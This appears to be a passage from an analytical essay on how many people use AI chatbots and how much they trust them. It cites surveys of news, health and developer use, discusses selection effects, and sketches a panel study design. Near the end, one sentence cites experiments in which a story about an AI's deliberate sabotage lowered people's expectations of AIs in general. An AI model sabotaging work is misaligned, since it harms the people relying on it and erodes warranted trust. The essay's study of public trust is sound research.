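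Use is growing in other countries too. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. Simon (2026), who co-wrote the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 51 per cent of people in the six countries with earlier data now use AI weekly. The Reuters Institute found 34 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in 2024.

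Many people also come across AI without choosing to. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes. In Pew's February survey, 60 per cent said they read them. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may therefore still have encountered AI errors.

Far fewer people use chatbots for news. In a Pew survey from 24 to 30 August 2026, 3 per cent of adults said they often got news this way, 12 per cent sometimes, 20 per cent rarely and 65 per cent never (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The share answering "often" or "sometimes" had risen from 9 to 15 per cent in a year. A July poll of 1,690 people gives a slightly higher total of 19 per cent (Verasight, 2026, *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source*). Only 8 per cent of American adults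 were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for health depend heavily on the question. In February, 20 per cent of adults told Pew that they used chatbots "to get medical advice". *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that in a June Pew survey of 3,488 adults, 34 per cent said they used them for at least one of eight health purposes. Health use is unlikely to have risen by 14 points in four months. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a lab result may not think of that as getting medical advice.

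### Why half of Americans don't use chatbots

In February, Pew gave the 2,502 non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots and asked how much each one applied to them.

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| "I don't trust them to give accurate information" | 45% | 30% | 23% |
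| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

Doubts about accuracy are at least a minor reason for not using chatbots among 75 per cent of non-users, or about 38 per cent of all adults. They are a major reason for about 23 per cent of all adults. These figures probably overstate how many people would start using chatbots if the answers were more accurate. People could give several major reasons, and someone who also has no interest in chatbots may stay away however accurate they become. Some may also have agreed with a reason that sounded sensible but would not have occurred to them.

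The answers don't show where the doubts came from. Some non-users may have experienced a failure themselves, by catching a chatbot in an error or seeing a bad search summary. Others may have read about a lawyer's fake citations or assumed that a machine would get things wrong.

Most non-users are unlikely to learn whether their doubts are still justified. Sixty-seven per cent said they were not too likely or not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, while 20 per cent said they were at least somewhat likely to use one.

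### Trust depends on who answers and what the question is

In recent surveys, the share of people who trust AI information ranges from 9 to 76 per cent. The lowest figure is from *State of the Facts 2026* (Torres, 2026), which reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,036 American adults from 29 July to 10 August. AP-NORC is a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The middle figures in the table are from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, published in June 2026, and the highest are from its nine-country survey.

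| Survey | Who answered | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres | American adults | Extremely or very confident that AI information is reliable and factual | 9% |
| Reuters Institute, Digital News Report | People who don't use chatbots | Trust news from chatbots | 17% |
| Reuters Institute, Digital News Report | Everyone surveyed | Trust news from chatbots | 20% |
| Reuters Institute, Digital News Report | People who use chatbots | Trust news from chatbots | 44% |
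| Simon | People who used AI for news | Trust the answers | 72% |
| Simon | People who used AI for factual questions | Trust the answers | 75% |
| Simon | People who used AI for advice | Trust the answers | 76% |

The AP-NORC figure is low partly because it includes only people who were extremely or very confident. Another 49 per cent were not very or not at all confident, which leaves about 42 per cent who were somewhere in between or did not answer. The question also covered information from "AI, chatbots, or search results", so some people may have had ordinary search results in mind. In the same poll, only 16 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information about health care, so low confidence wasn't limited to AI.

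The gap between 44 and 72 per cent is more surprising, because both figures describe users' trust in news from AI. The surveys covered different countries, which explains some of the gap, and differences in their questions may also contribute. People can trust the answers they have received while doubting chatbots as a source of news in general. There is no good evidence that trust rose sharply within a few months, as the two figures would suggest if they measured the same thing.

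Trust hardly varied by task in the nine-country survey, although audits have found that error rates vary widely between tasks. This may mean that users don't distinguish the tasks AI does reliably from those it doesn't. But each percentage covers only people who had chosen to use AI for that task, so someone who distrusts AI on the news and uses it only for recipes would not be counted in the 72 per cent figure.

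Americans who use chatbots for health also rate them positively. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47 per cent of these users called the information extremely or very helpful, 48 per cent somewhat helpful, and 5 per cent not too or not at all helpful. People may find an answer helpful because it is quick, free or easy to understand, even if it is inaccurate, and they may feel better informed without making better decisions. In the Oxford trial, access to a chatbot did not help participants choose the right course of action.

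Trust also varies widely by country. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, citing the Digital News Report, says 6 per cent of people in the UK trust chatbot answers, less than a third of the global figure. In the UK, 4 per cent use chatbots for news each week, compared with 6 per cent in the US, 12 per cent in Greece and 14 per cent in South Korea. Worse answers are unlikely to explain Britain's low trust, because British users have access to the leading chatbots, which probably work at least as well in English as in most other languages. News coverage, general attitudes to technology and the quality of the alternatives may matter more.

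### How often users report errors

In Pew Research Center's August 2026 survey, 57 per cent of people who ever got news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. That is about a fifth of all adults. Pew's *Study AI assistants often misrepresent news content* puts the figure at about half in the 2025 survey. In that earlier survey, a third of chatbot news users said they generally found it difficult to tell what was true, while 24 per cent found it easy. Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that the 2025 survey sampled 5,153 adults.

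These percentages are shares of people rather than answers, so they don't measure how often chatbots are wrong. They also depend on how many answers each person reads. If people notice an error in 2 per cent of answers, someone who reads ten answers has an 18 per cent chance of noticing at least one, and someone who reads 100 has an 87 per cent chance. Reports of inaccuracy could therefore rise as people use chatbots more, even if the answers get somewhat better.

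Most of the other 43 per cent said they rarely or never saw inaccurate information. Some of them must have missed errors if chatbots are still wrong as often as in the broadcasters' audit, which found significant accuracy problems in about one answer in five. But current models may make fewer errors, and people who rarely get news from chatbots may have read very few answers.

The 57 per cent leaves out people who noticed errors and stopped using chatbots for news, because they would now answer "never". The true share of people who have tried chatbots for news and found errors could therefore be higher. Still, many people notice errors and keep using chatbots for news. The share of adults who ever got news from chatbots rose from 25 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2026, although about half of these users were already reporting inaccuracies.

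### Developers trust AI less while using it more

Software developers are a useful comparison because many use AI every day and can often find its errors by running the code. The programming website Stack Overflow surveys them each year. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes the 2025 results, from more than 49,000 developers, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives the main figures. Forty-six per cent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33 per cent trusted it and 3 per cent trusted it highly. Yet 84 per cent used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76 per cent a year earlier, and 47 per cent used them daily.

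Distrust had risen from 31 per cent in 2024, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). ADTmag quotes a Stack Overflow figure that puts trust at 29 per cent, down from 40 per cent, but this doesn't match the 33 per cent figure. The exact level of trust is therefore uncertain, though both sets of figures suggest it fell.

The most common complaint was about code that was almost right, which can look plausible and compile but then take time to fix. Developers may find more of these errors than people who ask about the news, which would help explain why they trust AI less than the users in the Reuters Institute's survey. The two groups also answered different questions, so the gap between 33 and 75 per cent exaggerates the difference in trust.

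A change in who uses AI could also lower average trust without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the same 100 developers took part in both years, and only those who used AI or planned to were asked about trust. In 2024 that would be 76 people, about 24 of whom distrusted AI. If all eight who joined them in 2025 distrusted it, distrust would reach 32 out of 84, or 38 per cent. The actual figure was 46 per cent, so newcomers alone would not explain the rise.

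Different people may have answered each year. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide. The number of professional developers who answered its question on AI use has ranged from 26,004 to 67,237 a year. A change in who responded could explain some of the rise in distrust.

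Developers' trust in AI tools could also fall even as the tools improve, if developers start giving them harder work and see more failures as a result. A tool that fails on 5 per cent of small tasks might fail on 30 per cent of larger ones.

The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20 per cent of the most experienced developers highly distrusted AI. They may be better at spotting faults or more confident in their own work. The result does not show that longer use of AI lowers trust, because their experience was in software development and not necessarily in using AI. The survey was conducted before August 2025, and developers may think differently about today's much stronger models.

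### Why users trust AI more than non-users

Chatbot users are 2.6 times as likely as non-users to trust news from chatbots, at 44 versus 17 per cent. It is tempting to conclude that experience has reassured them. About 10 per cent of people in the Digital News Report use chatbots for news each week, so its results correspond roughly to these numbers for 1,000 people:

| | Trust news from chatbots | Do not say they trust it | Total |
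|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Do not | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

The same numbers could also mean that trust leads to use. Of the 197 people who trust news from chatbots, 22 per cent get news from them, compared with 7 per cent of the other 803. Perhaps experience changed nobody's opinion, and people who already trusted chatbots were about three times as likely to start using them for news.

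Users can also appear more trusting than non-users because people who lose trust in AI stop using it. In a hypothetical example, 100 people try a chatbot and 40 stop using it, mostly because they found errors. If 42 of the remaining 60 trust it, but only four of the 40 who left do, trust is 70 per cent among users and 46 per cent among everyone who tried it. A survey that asks only about current use would count the 40 who left as non-users, and their bad experiences would widen the gap in trust between users and non-users.

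All three processes probably occur. The Reuters Institute leans towards thinking that trust comes first, since using a chatbot for news is still a deliberate choice. It found that people use chatbots more in countries where trust in them is higher, and that trust and use are more closely related for chatbots than for social media, where people often come across news by accident. But if good experiences build trust, trust would also be higher in countries where more people have had good experiences with chatbots.

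The health survey also leaves cause and effect unclear. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60 per cent of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21 per cent of those who were more concerned. Attitudes to AI may affect whether people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, but a useful answer may also make someone more excited about AI.

Simon argues instead that trust is not central to why people rely on AI. In the nine-country survey, 64 per cent gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using it, and only 21 per cent said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. Reliability may still matter to these users, since a person might require an assistant to be reliable enough and then choose it over a search engine because it is faster. People who found AI unreliable may also have stopped using it or never started, and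 their reasons would not appear among users' answers. Doubts about accuracy are common among American non-users.

### Distrust that has other causes

General survey questions about AI measure much more than opinions of its accuracy. In Pew's February survey, 40 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected a positive one. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 71 per cent thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 63 per cent thought it was advancing too quickly. People could hold all these views and still believe that chatbots nearly always give correct answers.

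Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do but are more likely to expect it to harm society and them personally. Kikuchi and colleagues cite other Pew research in which young adults were increasingly wary of AI and worried that it would take jobs. A more reliable system might increase the worry about jobs, since an employer could more easily use it to replace people.

Opinions of AI companies also seem to depend on more than people's experience with AI. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, although chatbot use grew a lot between the two surveys. There was no political split in 2024, but by 2026, 65 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners lacked confidence in the companies, compared with 53 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners. Supporters of both parties can use the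 same chatbots, so differences in how often they encounter errors are unlikely to explain the split.

Simon reports that 67 per cent of people in the nine countries had not used an AI agent in the previous week, and only 14 per cent had used one for a real task. Most opinions of agents must therefore rest largely on what people have heard, so reports of misconduct by agents may affect trust in them. In the spillover experiments by Manoli and colleagues, a story about one AI's deliberate sabotage made people expect worse behaviour from AIs in general. After such a story, someone might reasonably refuse to give an agent access to their email but still trust a chatbot to answer factual questions.

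### What a survey of the same people would have to measure

Following the same people over time would show whether trust or use came first. It would also show changes that separate surveys can miss. Two surveys could both find that 20 per cent of people trust chatbots, even if half of those who trusted them in the first survey had since lost their trust and an equal number of others had gained it. Pew can question the same people again because everyone in its surveys belongs to a standing panel, but its published AI reports compare overall results and don't track how individuals' answers change.

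Researchers would need to start surveying people before they first used a product, and keep surveying those who stopped using it. In each round, participants would estimate how many of their next ten requests of a certain kind the assistant would get right. A general question about trust in AI would not be enough on its own, but researchers should ask it separately, along with questions about jobs, privacy and AI companies. Researchers would also need to know which product and version each participant was using, and which failures participants had heard about in the news.

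Participants can't report errors they didn't notice, and their memory of the others is unreliable. With permission, the researchers could collect a random sample of each person's conversations and have experts check the answers. They could then compare the actual error rate with the rate the person noticed and the rate they estimated. Usage records would also be better than self-reports, which seem to overstate how often people click on sources.

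Measuring the effect of a single error would take many people. Suppose 1,000 users estimate their assistant's accuracy every month, and 100 of them catch a serious error one month. If monthly changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers could measure the average effect of catching an error to within about 4 points. A year of data would narrow this to a little over 1 point if the months were independent. That would be precise enough to detect a fall of about 7 points, which the Beta-Binomial model can predict after a single error.

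Even this would not fully establish the cause, because people who catch errors may check more carefully or set harder tasks. The researchers could address this by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants which of their sampled answers were wrong, and telling the rest a few months later. Any difference in trust or use between the groups during those months would be an effect of learning about the errors.

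Frequent questions about errors could also make participants more alert to them than ordinary users are. Comparing participants with a separate group surveyed only at the start and end would show how much the study had changed people's behaviour. The panel might still be unrepresentative. The response rate for Pew's February survey was 3 per cent, counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later dropped out. Weighting the results by age, education and similar traits may not correct for differences between participants and non-participants in how willing they are to trust.
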